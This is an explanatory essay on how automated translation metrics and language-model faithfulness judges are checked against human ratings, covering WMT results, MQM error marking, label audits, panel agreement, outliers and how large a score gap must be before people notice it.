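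Two features of the comparison probably contribute to the judges' poor showing. First, the three segment-level leaders had a human reference translation to compare with, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did not. TASER, which entered in both forms, scored 0.549 with the reference and 0.499 without it. Second, language models asked for a score out of 100 tend to reuse a few round numbers, and tie calibration can't separate translations that a judge has scored as equal. Lavie and colleagues don't list this coarse scoring among their possible causes, but it would explain how Claude 4 could rank systems so well and single translations so badly. Two systems' averages over many passages can differ even if each score is one of a few round numbers.

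Faithfulness judges have no reference answer, so the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, are the more relevant comparison. Language-model judges led at both levels on these pairs. GEMBA-v2, which prompts GPT-4.1 mini, had the best system-level score at 0.764, and TASER had the best segment-level score at 0.528, just ahead of MetricX-25 at 0.514. These results cover only two language pairs, but they don't suggest that language models are especially bad at judging single outputs when no scorer has a reference.

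Another test in the same round was closer to filtering. Lavie and colleagues used six languages in which some translations had failed catastrophically, meaning that human raters scored them below 10 out of 100, often because the system had written in the wrong language, dialect or script. For each scorer, they chose the cutoff that best separated these failures from the other translations. They measured the result by F1, which is high only if a scorer catches most of the failures and most of its flags are correct. Claude 4 had the best average F1 among the automatic scorers, despite its poor segment-level accuracy. Its F1 for Serbian was 73 per cent, compared with 17 for chrF and 86 for a second human rater.

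The segment-level test only requires chrF to rank translations of the same passage, but catching failures with one cutoff requires scores that are comparable across passages. A low chrF score may only mean that the reference used different words. A high F1 can also be misleading. On Egyptian Arabic, Sentinel-src reached an F1 of 76 per cent without seeing any translations, probably because so many had failed that flagging nearly everything worked quite well.

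The 2026 round took place in Budapest at the end of October and covered 21 language pairs. WMT (2026) replaced the references written from scratch with machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected, which may make reference-based metrics less dominant. According to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the organisers' findings are titled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This would be a marked change from 2025, when the small open models did badly with the organisers' standard prompt. Aya Expanse 8B, for example, scored 0.576 at the system level and 0.199 at the segment level.

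### How researchers check faithfulness judges

Faithfulness researchers usually take answers that people have labelled as supported or unsupported and count how often the judge's labels match. When few answers are faulty, a judge that flags almost nothing can still have high plain accuracy. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity, so a judge that passes every answer gets 50 per cent however rare the faulty ones are. The accuracy figures for MiniCheck, the small trained checker, are balanced accuracies.

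*Chance-corrected agreement* starts from the same problem. Cohen's κ (kappa) takes the observed agreement between judge and people, subtracts the agreement expected if each had assigned the same number of flags at random, and divides by the most that the difference could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Matthews correlation coefficient is Pearson's *r* computed on yes-or-no labels written as 1 and 0. It is 1 when a judge's flags match the human labels perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

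The choice of measure can decide which judge a developer uses. The counts given earlier for GPT-5's two prompts on FACTS Grounding yield the following results, alongside those of a rule that passes everything:

| Measure | Original prompt | Modified prompt | Pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 79% | 72% | 79% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0 |
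| Matthews correlation | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0 |

The original prompt has higher plain accuracy than the modified one, but it is no more accurate than judging without reading the answers. The other measures favour the modified prompt, though it doesn't score like a strong judge on any of them.

All of these measures require a yes-or-no verdict. If a judge gives a graded score, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, as Honovich and colleagues did in 2022 for TRUE, a collection of labelled datasets. The curve plots the share of unsupported answers caught against the share of supported answers wrongly flagged, at every cutoff. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half. AUC is therefore a kind of pairwise accuracy, but unlike WMT's segment-level measure, it allows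 pairs from different documents.

A good AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions at the cutoff a developer picks. Garland and Berger show two translation scorers with similar AUCs. One has the higher Matthews correlation at its best cutoff, but that correlation drops quickly if the cutoff moves. The other has a slightly lower peak but a wider range of cutoffs that work nearly as well. A developer who can tune the cutoff on plenty of labelled local data might choose the first, while one who has to take a cutoff from another dataset would be safer with the second.

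Translation researchers have recently added a check of the same kind. For the 2026 task of finding error-free passages, WMT chose the Matthews correlation as the main measure because one class would probably be much larger than the other. The task's baselines include a rule that labels every passage as containing errors. Teams in the score-prediction task also had to supply a cutoff so that the organisers could test their scores as filters.

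Faithfulness researchers seldom test whether an automated judge ranks many systems as people would. Levy and colleagues, for example, compared one judge's ranking with another's, but two judges can agree because they share a bias.

### Evidence for a filter and evidence for a leaderboard

A hospital that wants an automated judge to hold back faulty drafts needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity on drafts like its own, at the cutoff it will use. A system-level score can't show this, since the judge in the chatbot example ranked four systems perfectly but missed half of the faulty answers. WMT's segment-level accuracy can't either, because it doesn't test one cutoff across all segments. Among the translation checks, the detection of catastrophic failures and the new error-free task come closest to what the hospital needs.

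Checking a judge that ranks systems on a leaderboard requires human labels on the outputs of many systems. Four are too few, because a judge that ordered them at random would get the order right once in 24 tries on average. About 20 systems, as in WMT's 2025 data, give about 190 pairs to test. A benchmark's balanced accuracy can't replace this check, because it averages over answers and can hide a judge's leniency towards one model. The FACTS Grounding judges, for example, preferred their own answers.

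Even a judge that ranks systems well may exaggerate small gaps between them. Lavie and colleagues estimated that two translation systems must differ by 3.0 points on BLEU, or 6.1 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge, for an 80 per cent chance that human raters also find a significant difference. Gaps of 0.87 and 1.5 points were enough for the metrics' own scores to differ significantly. A leaderboard could therefore report a statistically significant lead of two points on GPT-4.1's scale that human raters might well not confirm. Lavie and colleagues warn that these thresholds don't replace significance tests or human evaluation. The thresholds also apply only to translation, so faithfulness leaderboards would need their own.

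The same labels could provide some of the evidence for both uses. If a labelled benchmark contains answers from several systems, its developers can report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system. Similar values across systems would support using the judge for a leaderboard, and large differences would show which systems benefit from the judge's errors.

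## The human judgments that metrics are checked against

All the measures of agreement described so far treat the human judgments as correct, but in translation those judgments were often poor. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers showed that raters with too little skill or context had misranked translation systems, which also distorted the ranking of metrics. WMT's metric comparisons then adopted a stricter standard, in which experts mark individual errors. The labels in faithfulness benchmarks have similar problems, and researchers have only recently begun to audit them.

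### The claim of human-level translation

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), researchers at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. The paper defines parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores that people give to machine and human translations of a test set. Worse raters make this standard easier to meet, and if raters scored at random, almost any system would pass. Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored single sentences.

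Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations. On isolated sentences, the professionals also saw no clear difference in accuracy. Excluding ties, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 judgments. On whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, a significant majority. In one six-sentence article about an app called "WeChat Move the Car", the machine gave the app three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". A reader who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that inconsistency.

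The translators agreed only weakly with one another (Cohen's κ between 0.13 and 0.32), so their preference for the human translations was moderate, but it was enough to undermine the claim of parity.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran the larger test, reported in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They chose ten sets of translations for each of two WMT 2020 test sets, English–German (1,418 passages) and Chinese–English (2,000 passages). Human translators produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones. Six professionals per language pair marked errors using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, and three of them read each passage.

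An MQM rater highlights each error in the text, names its type (a mistranslation, an omission, bad grammar and so on) and decides how severe it is. Freitag and colleagues turned the marks into points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to analyse | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A passage with one major mistranslation, one awkward phrase and one badly spaced comma gets 6.1 points, and a lower score is better. Raters marked at most five errors per passage. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems.

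They also left out the "critical" severity that many MQM schemes include, because what counts as critical often depends on the setting. A translation that tells a patient to keep taking tablets she should stop would get a 5-point penalty, the same as any other major error. Leaving it out is reasonable for news, but a hospital would probably want the extra level.

The new rankings were very different from WMT's. For English–German, WMT had used a mix of researchers and translators, who scored passages from 0 to 100:

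| English–German translation | MQM points per passage | MQM rank | WMT rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation A | 0.91 | 2 | 4 |
| Human paraphrase | 1.41 | 3 | 10 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT (machine) | 2.02 | 4 | 3 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2.25 | 5 | 2 |

The paraphrase was a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. WMT's raters ranked it last of the ten, but the MQM raters ranked it above every machine system. For Chinese–English, where WMT had used crowd workers, the two rankings were negatively correlated. The crowd workers rated only one human translation and ranked it below all eight machine systems, while the professional MQM raters ranked it above all eight.

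Much of the improvement seems to come from the choice of raters. A separate group of professionals who gave each passage just a score from 0 to 6 also ranked every human translation above every machine translation, while crowd workers using the same scale did not.

The ranking of the metrics also changed completely. When MQM replaced the WMT ratings, the metrics' average Kendall's τ with the human ranking of machine systems rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for English–German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese–English. Most metrics agreed with the MQM raters better than WMT's own human raters did, so for some purposes WMT had been testing metrics against a standard less accurate than the metrics.

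The MQM ratings also exposed a weakness in the metrics. When Freitag and colleagues had the metrics rank human translations alongside machine ones, average τ fell to 0.12 and 0.16. The metrics could order machine translations fairly well but often failed to rank the better human translations above them. A faithfulness judge tested only on current chatbots' answers might have the same trouble with other kinds of answers, such as doctors'.

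Expert ratings have limits too, partly because some raters are stricter than others. The strictest Chinese–English rater gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per passage and the most lenient gave 3.50, although they rated similar amounts of output from the same systems. Freitag and colleagues estimated that ranking systems reliably takes 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

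Which kinds of error decide an MQM ranking also depends on the systems in the test, as Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, show. An MQM total adds accuracy errors to fluency errors, and the ranking mostly follows whichever of the two varies more between systems. Shayegh and Kazemi measure the balance as

β = variance of accuracy scores / (variance of accuracy scores + variance of fluency scores)

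If the systems' accuracy scores have a variance of 4 and their fluency scores a variance of 1, β is 0.8, and metrics sensitive to accuracy will do well. If the variances are reversed, β is 0.2, and metrics sensitive to fluency will do well under the same rating scheme. Shayegh and Kazemi propose weighting the systems differently to reach a chosen β, which would let a developer in medicine or law prioritize accuracy.

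### Metrics that outrank human raters

Proietti and colleagues evaluated human raters alongside metrics, with MQM as the standard. They used seven WMT test sets that more than one group of people had rated. They treated one group's MQM ratings as the correct answers and measured how well the other groups and the metrics matched them. No rater contributed to two groups. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments, for the human group and the metric with the best system-level results.

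| Test set | Human group: systems | Human group: segments | Metric | Metric: systems | Metric: segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 0.965 | 0.589 | BLEURT-0.2 | 0.868 | 0.508 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 0.921 | 0.528 | BLEURT-0.2 | 0.726 | 0.506 |
| 2022 English–German | 0.945 | 0.556 | MetricX-23-QE | 0.949 | 0.576 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 0.872 | 0.476 | MetricX-23 | 0.877 | 0.484 |
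| 2023 English–German | 0.935 | 0.584 | GEMBA-MQM | 0.945 | 0.585 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 0.955 | 0.517 | GEMBA-MQM | 0.932 | 0.528 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 0.801 | 0.638 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.861 | 0.672 |

At the system level, human raters were clearly ahead in 2020, the differences in 2022 and 2023 were not statistically significant, and the metric was clearly ahead only in 2024. The human raters that year were at a disadvantage in matching MQM ratings because they had used a different scheme, Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark errors and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100.

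Proietti and colleagues think it is premature to claim that metrics have reached human parity. The segment-level measure tends to favour scorers that use a continuous scale, whereas people give a limited number of distinct scores. Some of the human ratings may also be poor. On the 2023 English–German set, most groups of human raters were statistically tied with BLEU, but only 145 passages had ratings from every group.

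The test sets may be too easy as well. On the 2024 set, a control that scores only how well the translation reads tied with the human group at the system level and beat it at the segment level. If most of the remaining differences between translations are minor and stylistic, the test is weak evidence of whether a metric can catch a serious error.

Their last reason, that a metric may have learned the habits of the raters who supplied the correct answers, applies to any judge trained on human labels. Suppose two raters each give the right yes-or-no label 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. A perfect judge would agree with either rater on 90 per cent, so a judge that agrees with one of them on 95 per cent must be repeating some of that rater's mistakes.

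### What audits of faithfulness labels have found

Most faithfulness benchmarks attach one label to a whole summary. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful, but annotators apparently tend to accept a summary that is mostly right. Zhang and colleagues had five language models label every sentence in four benchmarks, then combined each summary's labels by taking either the mean or the minimum. The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. With the largest model on the HaluEval benchmark, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

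Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. These made up 2 to 40 per cent of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reread 78 of the flagged sentences and agreed that 61 were unsupported. On these benchmarks, a strict judge would lose marks for catching real errors, while a lenient judge that averages would score higher.

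Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks. Four language models labelled each claim, and three further checks removed cases where the models' reasoning was poor. That left 344 claims on which at least one model had made a plausible case against the benchmark's label. Two of the researchers then reviewed these claims, at about four minutes per claim. Their first-round agreement was only 52.4 per cent. After a second round, they classed 117 labels (6.7 per cent of all 1,749) as wrong and 159 (9.1 per cent) as ambiguous, and attributed the other 68 disagreements to errors by the models.

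These corrections changed the judges' ranking. Before the audit, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was second of the nine judges compared, just ahead of OpenAI's o1. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, o1 was second and MiniCheck fifth. They excluded the four models that had picked out the suspect claims, since those models might have had an unfair advantage.

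A later audit, *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion by a less careful method. It compared the labels in two older sets of news summaries with the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the researchers reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with each other on 88 per cent in one set and 83 per cent in the other. Where both models contradicted the original label, the final decision sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one set and 55 of 63 in the other. But the reviewers could see the models' explanations while they decided, which may have swayed them, and if they still disagreed after discussion, the models' own verdicts counted as votes. For both reasons, the figures probably overstate how often the models were right.

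The audits also differ on the direction of the errors. In the collection that Seo and colleagues checked, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, so the original annotators had apparently been too strict. Atasoy and colleagues, by contrast, settled most of their disputed cases as unsupported. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the labels of RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers with unsupported passages marked, with a refined version. The two differ on 1,546 answers, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked no error. Careless reading can't explain all of these differences, so the auditors were probably also using different rules about what a source supports.

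### Claims that divide careful readers

A summary of a newspaper article states that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The article says only that he "collected his sixth" green jacket. Anyone who follows golf knows that the Masters champion receives a green jacket, and will consider the claim supported. Other readers may not. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, use this example to define a separate category for claims that depend on outside knowledge. If D is the document, E is reliable knowledge about the world, and s is a sentence of the summary, then s belongs in the category when

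D does not imply s, but D and E together do.

Two graduate students used this definition and several others to label 2,044 sentences from summaries by a range of models. The source document stated 61 per cent of the sentences more or less directly and implied another 13 per cent. About 15 per cent were unfaithful, and 9 per cent depended on outside knowledge. Fewer than 1 per cent were ambiguously worded, as when a summary says that a factory moved because of "protests in 2007" and 2007 could be the year of the protests or of the move. The same researchers found mistakes in the labels of FaithBench, an earlier benchmark that had also tried to separate such cases.

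A system's reported error rate can depend heavily on how a benchmark treats outside knowledge. About 6 per cent of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and a further 16 per cent fell into the two uncertain categories, mostly because they relied on outside knowledge. GPT-5's error rate would be about 6 per cent on a benchmark that accepts the uncertain sentences and about 22 per cent on one that rejects them.

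Other disputes are about how much a reader may infer. Seo and colleagues attributed 38 per cent of their ambiguous cases to incomplete or indirect information in the document, such as a surname where the claim has the full name. Another 30 per cent came from vague or ambiguous wording, 20 per cent from outside knowledge, and 10 per cent from numbers, such as 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the claim. In the refined RAGTruth labels, 18 per cent of the newly marked passages are inferences stated as facts and 8 per cent rely on prior knowledge. A more lenient annotator could reasonably have left many of those unmarked.

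Adding annotators helps with careless mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark that began with two annotators per answer and added two more, and then another two, when there was no clear majority. The project later dropped annotators whose labels a statistical model had identified as unreliable. But if six people each apply their own rule about background knowledge, the majority label will depend mainly on who was in the group. In the green jacket case, the developer has to choose a rule and write it into the instructions.

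The rule for combining votes can also change the labels without anyone noticing. Atasoy and colleagues describe two common rules. In one dataset, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it full marks. In the other, a sentence counts as faithful if two of three experts judge it so. The same three opinions about a one-sentence summary could therefore get it labeled unfaithful in the first dataset and faithful in the second.

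### Agreement among several judges

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that language models used as judges can agree because they share a bias toward surface features such as tidy formatting and a confident tone. Developers may be tempted to trust such agreement because human labels are expensive and disputed. In the paper's experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. Averaged over all tasks, the judges' scores ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72.

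In one task, the judges scored an investor pitch for a proposed Chinese after-school tutoring company. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. Both responses praised the format and the growth figures, but neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Song and colleagues then used a longer procedure that began with each judge writing out background knowledge of the subject. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

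Much of the usual agreement also depended on a shared scoring form. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the average correlation was about 0.24. It rose to 0.62 when the judges wrote their own criteria under the same five headings, such as "content" and "style".

Song and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with, so they can't show that the longer procedure made the scores more accurate rather than just noisier. They argue that noise should have lowered agreement on all the tasks, whereas agreement rose on educational and academic tasks and fell on literary ones. This is some evidence for their view, but it comes from the answers of only two models. The tasks were also open-ended writing, where a judge needs outside knowledge to spot a bad business plan, for example, while a faithfulness judge is given the source to check against.

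More direct evidence comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one short text implied another, contradicted it or did neither, which is very close to deciding whether a source supports a claim. Kohli used 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people, and counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the human majority. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

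k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. On a second dataset, the majority was right on 77.7 per cent and the best judge on 84.2 per cent. When all nine judges gave the same label, that label was wrong about one time in eleven.

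Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are only minority opinions. Several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are also old. Better models will make fewer errors, but the models on a panel could still make the same errors as each other.

The audits of faithfulness labels have this problem too, because they used models to decide which labels people should recheck. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, no person reread a claim if all four models agreed with its original label. Any wrong label that all four models agreed with stayed in the benchmark, so the true share of wrong labels is probably higher than 6.7 per cent. An auditor could estimate how much higher by having people reread a random sample of the claims where the models agreed with the original label.

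## Why agreement falls when systems are close in quality

A metric's agreement with human ratings depends partly on which systems are compared, so better ratings alone don't settle how far to trust it. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reports correlations of around 0.9 between the leading metrics and human ratings across all the systems submitted for a language pair. WMT's organisers then dropped the worst systems step by step, recomputing the correlation each time. In seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero, and sometimes below, as the comparison narrowed to the best systems.

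In English–German, for example, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.969 across all 22 systems but below 0.5 across the best ten. It was negative across both the best six and the best four, meaning that BLEU tended to give the better systems lower scores. The correlations of most other metrics fell in a similar way in the same seven language pairs.

This was worrying because developers mostly compare a good system with a slightly better one. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. Not all of the 2019 results fit the natural explanation that metrics are especially weak on good translations, perhaps because a very good translation can use quite different words from the reference. For English–Chinese, the correlations rose as the set narrowed to the best systems.

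### Small groups of similar systems

In 2020, Mathur and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to test whether metrics are worse at scoring good translations. In four language pairs, the best systems had come close to human quality, so such a weakness should have been clearest there. The correlations fell for German–English and English–German, but they stayed about the same for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. They also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

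Mathur and colleagues then computed the correlation over a rolling window of four systems, moving up the ranking one system at a time from the four worst to the four best. They did the same with windows of eight. With windows of four, the correlation fluctuated along the whole ranking. It was steadier with windows of eight, but neither size showed a consistent trend with quality. If metrics failed only on good output, the correlation would have been high along most of the ranking and dropped at the top.

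For German–English, BLEU and chrF correlated almost perfectly with the human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but on the top four the correlation was close to −1. The two groups share three systems, so swapping one system reversed the result. This can happen when the shared systems are nearly tied, because the fourth system then determines the sign of the correlation.

Four systems are too few to measure a metric's correlation with human scores reliably. If the two sets of scores were unrelated and both followed a normal distribution, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely in a sample of four, so one useless metric in ten would show a correlation above 0.8. Even if a metric's true correlation were 0.9, samples of four could easily give anything from about −0.4 to almost 1, whereas samples of 22 would mostly give between 0.77 and 0.96.

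Mathur and colleagues concluded that WMT's usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics are less reliable on good translations. Metrics could still have this weakness, but the 2019 result doesn't demonstrate it. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the low correlations come partly from how close in quality the systems in a group are. If people can't find a significant difference between any of the four systems in a group, whether a metric agrees with their ranking depends largely on chance.

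### Outliers

In the earlier outlier example, five systems had human scores of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 20. A metric that ranked the four good systems in reverse order still had a correlation of 0.997 with the human scores.

A common way to find such outliers is to remove any system more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. But the outlier affects both the mean and the standard deviation. In the example the mean is 69.2 and the standard deviation is 24.6, so the bad system is only 2.0 standard deviations below the mean and stays in. Mathur and colleagues therefore use medians, which a single extreme value hardly changes. If *s* stands for the systems' human scores, they compute

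MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

and remove a system if its *z* is above 2.5 or below −2.5. MAD stands for median absolute deviation, and the factor 1.483 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. In the example, the median is 81 and the distances from it are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 61. The median distance is 1, so the MAD is 1.483 and the bad system has a *z* of about −41. Without it, the metric's correlation is −1.

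The test uses only the human scores. If people rate a system as average and the metric gives it an extremely high score, the metric has made an error, and removing the system would hide that error.

Twelve of the 18 language pairs contained outliers. English–German had two, with a large effect on the correlations:

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
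| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

ESIM is a metric trained on human ratings. YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source and uses no reference, which makes it the closest of the six metrics to a faithfulness judge. It looked only a little worse than BLEU on all 22 systems, but once two systems were removed, its scores had no relation to the human ratings.

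An outlier can also make a good metric look bad. For Gujarati–English, YiSi-2 scored one bad system far too high, so its correlation was −0.57 with that system and 0.82 without it. That was a real error, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. A faithfulness benchmark that includes one very weak model should probably publish both correlations too.

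### The effect of a narrower range

The correlation would fall among similar systems even if the metric were equally accurate on every system. Suppose a system's metric score *m* depends on its human score *h* as follows:

m = a + b × h + e

Here *a* and *b* are constants and *e* is the metric's error, which has the same typical size for good and bad systems. If the human scores have a standard deviation of σ and the errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the squared correlation is

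r² = b²σ² / (b²σ² + s²)

Now take a group of similar systems whose human scores have a standard deviation of only uσ, where *u* is less than 1. The errors are as large as before, so the new correlation *r'* satisfies

r'² = b²u²σ² / (b²u²σ² + s²)

The first formula implies that s² = b²σ²(1 − r²)/r². Substituting this into the second and taking the square root gives

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For a metric with a correlation of 0.9 over the full range, the results are:

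| Spread compared with the full range (u) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |

Suppose the human scores of all the systems have a standard deviation of 8 points, and *b* is 1. A correlation of 0.9 then means that the metric's errors have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, small enough to leave the overall ranking mostly right. If a developer looks only at the best systems, whose human scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the errors are almost twice as large as the differences between the systems. The correlation drops to 0.46, although the metric has not changed.

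The English–German figures allow a rough check of the formula. With *u* set to 0.35 and the outliers removed, it gives correlations of 0.81 for BLEU and TER, 0.86 for chrF, and 0.93 for ESIM and YiSi-1. All five are within 0.03 of the actual values, so the narrower range can explain almost all of the drop. For YiSi-2, the formula gives 0.63 but the actual value was −0.01, a gap too large to be due to chance with 20 systems. The outliers had hidden a real weakness in YiSi-2, while the other five metrics seem to have been about as accurate on the remaining systems as before.

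The formula also treats the human scores as exact. They are averages of a limited number of ratings, and their errors matter more when systems are close. If the standard deviation of the systems' true quality is 2 points and the human averages have errors of the same size, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with those averages. The 0.46 in the example would drop to about 0.32.

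### Choosing between two systems

A developer can't tell from a correlation whether to replace an old system with a new one, so Mathur and colleagues also checked how often a difference in metric score matched a significant difference in the human ratings, using all 1,362 pairs of systems in the 2019 data.

BLEU often disagreed with people about which differences between systems were significant. People judged one system significantly better in half of the pairs where BLEU showed no significant difference. They found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs where the BLEU difference was significant but smaller than 3 points. Even when the gap was 3 to 5 points, human ratings showed similar quality in about a quarter of the pairs. Most published papers at the time reported gains of 1 or 2 BLEU points.

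No threshold for BLEU gains avoids both accepting false improvements and rejecting real ones. A journal editor who wanted to publish only real improvements would have to require a very large gain, while a developer who didn't want to discard good ideas would have to accept almost any change. Using chrF, YiSi-1 or ESIM instead reduced the errors but didn't eliminate this trade-off. Checking several metrics was only of limited help, because more than half of the wrong decisions made with any one of the five metrics were also made with the other four.

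These figures probably make the metrics look somewhat worse than they were. They rely on the older kind of human ratings, which experts later contradicted, and "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few ratings to detect one.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) had much more data for *To Ship or Not to Ship*. Their employer, Microsoft, had collected 2.3 million sentence ratings across 4,380 systems while deciding which translation models to release. Paid bilingual annotators compared two to four systems at a time on about 500 sentences. Kocmi and colleagues counted how often each metric favoured the system that people had rated higher in the resulting 3,344 pairs.

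The table shows this accuracy for pairs of systems that are increasingly far apart in quality. The figures for pairs whose human scores don't differ significantly are calculated from the totals in the paper.

| Metric | No significant human difference (1,627 pairs) | Significant, p between 0.05 and 0.001 (541 pairs) | Significant, p below 0.001 (1,176 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 70% | 91% | 99% |
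| COMET-src (no reference) | 70% | 89% | 98% |
| chrF | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| BLEU | 60% | 74% | 95% |

When people saw a very clear difference between two systems, even BLEU was nearly always right. On the less clear pairs, BLEU was wrong about a quarter of the time and COMET about a tenth. A test made up mostly of easy pairs will therefore make a poor metric look almost as good as a good one. The 60 to 70 per cent accuracy on the closest pairs is harder to interpret, because the human preference there may itself be due to chance.

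In 203 pairs, BLEU scored one system higher and people significantly preferred the other. The median BLEU gap in those pairs was 1.3 points, about the size of the gains researchers were publishing.

Significance tests on the metric scores help, but they also exclude some pairs of systems that people can tell apart. When Kocmi and colleagues ignored every pair without a significant difference in metric score, COMET's accuracy rose from 83 to 95 per cent and BLEU's from 75 to 83 per cent. However, people saw a significant difference in 17 per cent of the pairs excluded using COMET and 27 per cent of those excluded using BLEU.

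### How large a gap has to be

A significance test can show whether a difference in metric scores could be an accident of which sentences were in the test, but not whether people would notice the difference. With enough sentences, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by drawing larger and larger test sets for the same systems. The p-value kept falling while the gap in scores stayed about the same.

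One study proposed using the size of the gap between two systems' metric scores to estimate how likely people are to agree with the metric about which system is better. From an enlarged Microsoft collection of 6,530 system pairs, it took the 300 pairs whose gaps were closest to a given size and calculated how often the metric agreed with people on them. It repeated this for every size of gap and fitted a smooth curve to the results. A developer can look up a particular gain on the curve to see how far to trust it.

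| Metric | Gap for 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 (no reference) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

A point on one metric can't be compared directly with a point on another. A one-point gain on CometKiwi-22 is strong evidence that a system is better, but on BLEU it is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. BLEU never reached 90 per cent agreement, even with gaps of 6 points.

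Agreement depends as much on whether the same team built both systems as on the size of the gap between them. A gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with the human preference about 90 per cent of the time when the systems were successive versions from the same team, but only about 55 per cent of the time when different teams had built them. Two versions of one system tend to share a style, so a change in word overlap is more likely to reflect a change in quality. CometKiwi-22 was much less affected by whether the systems came from the same team.

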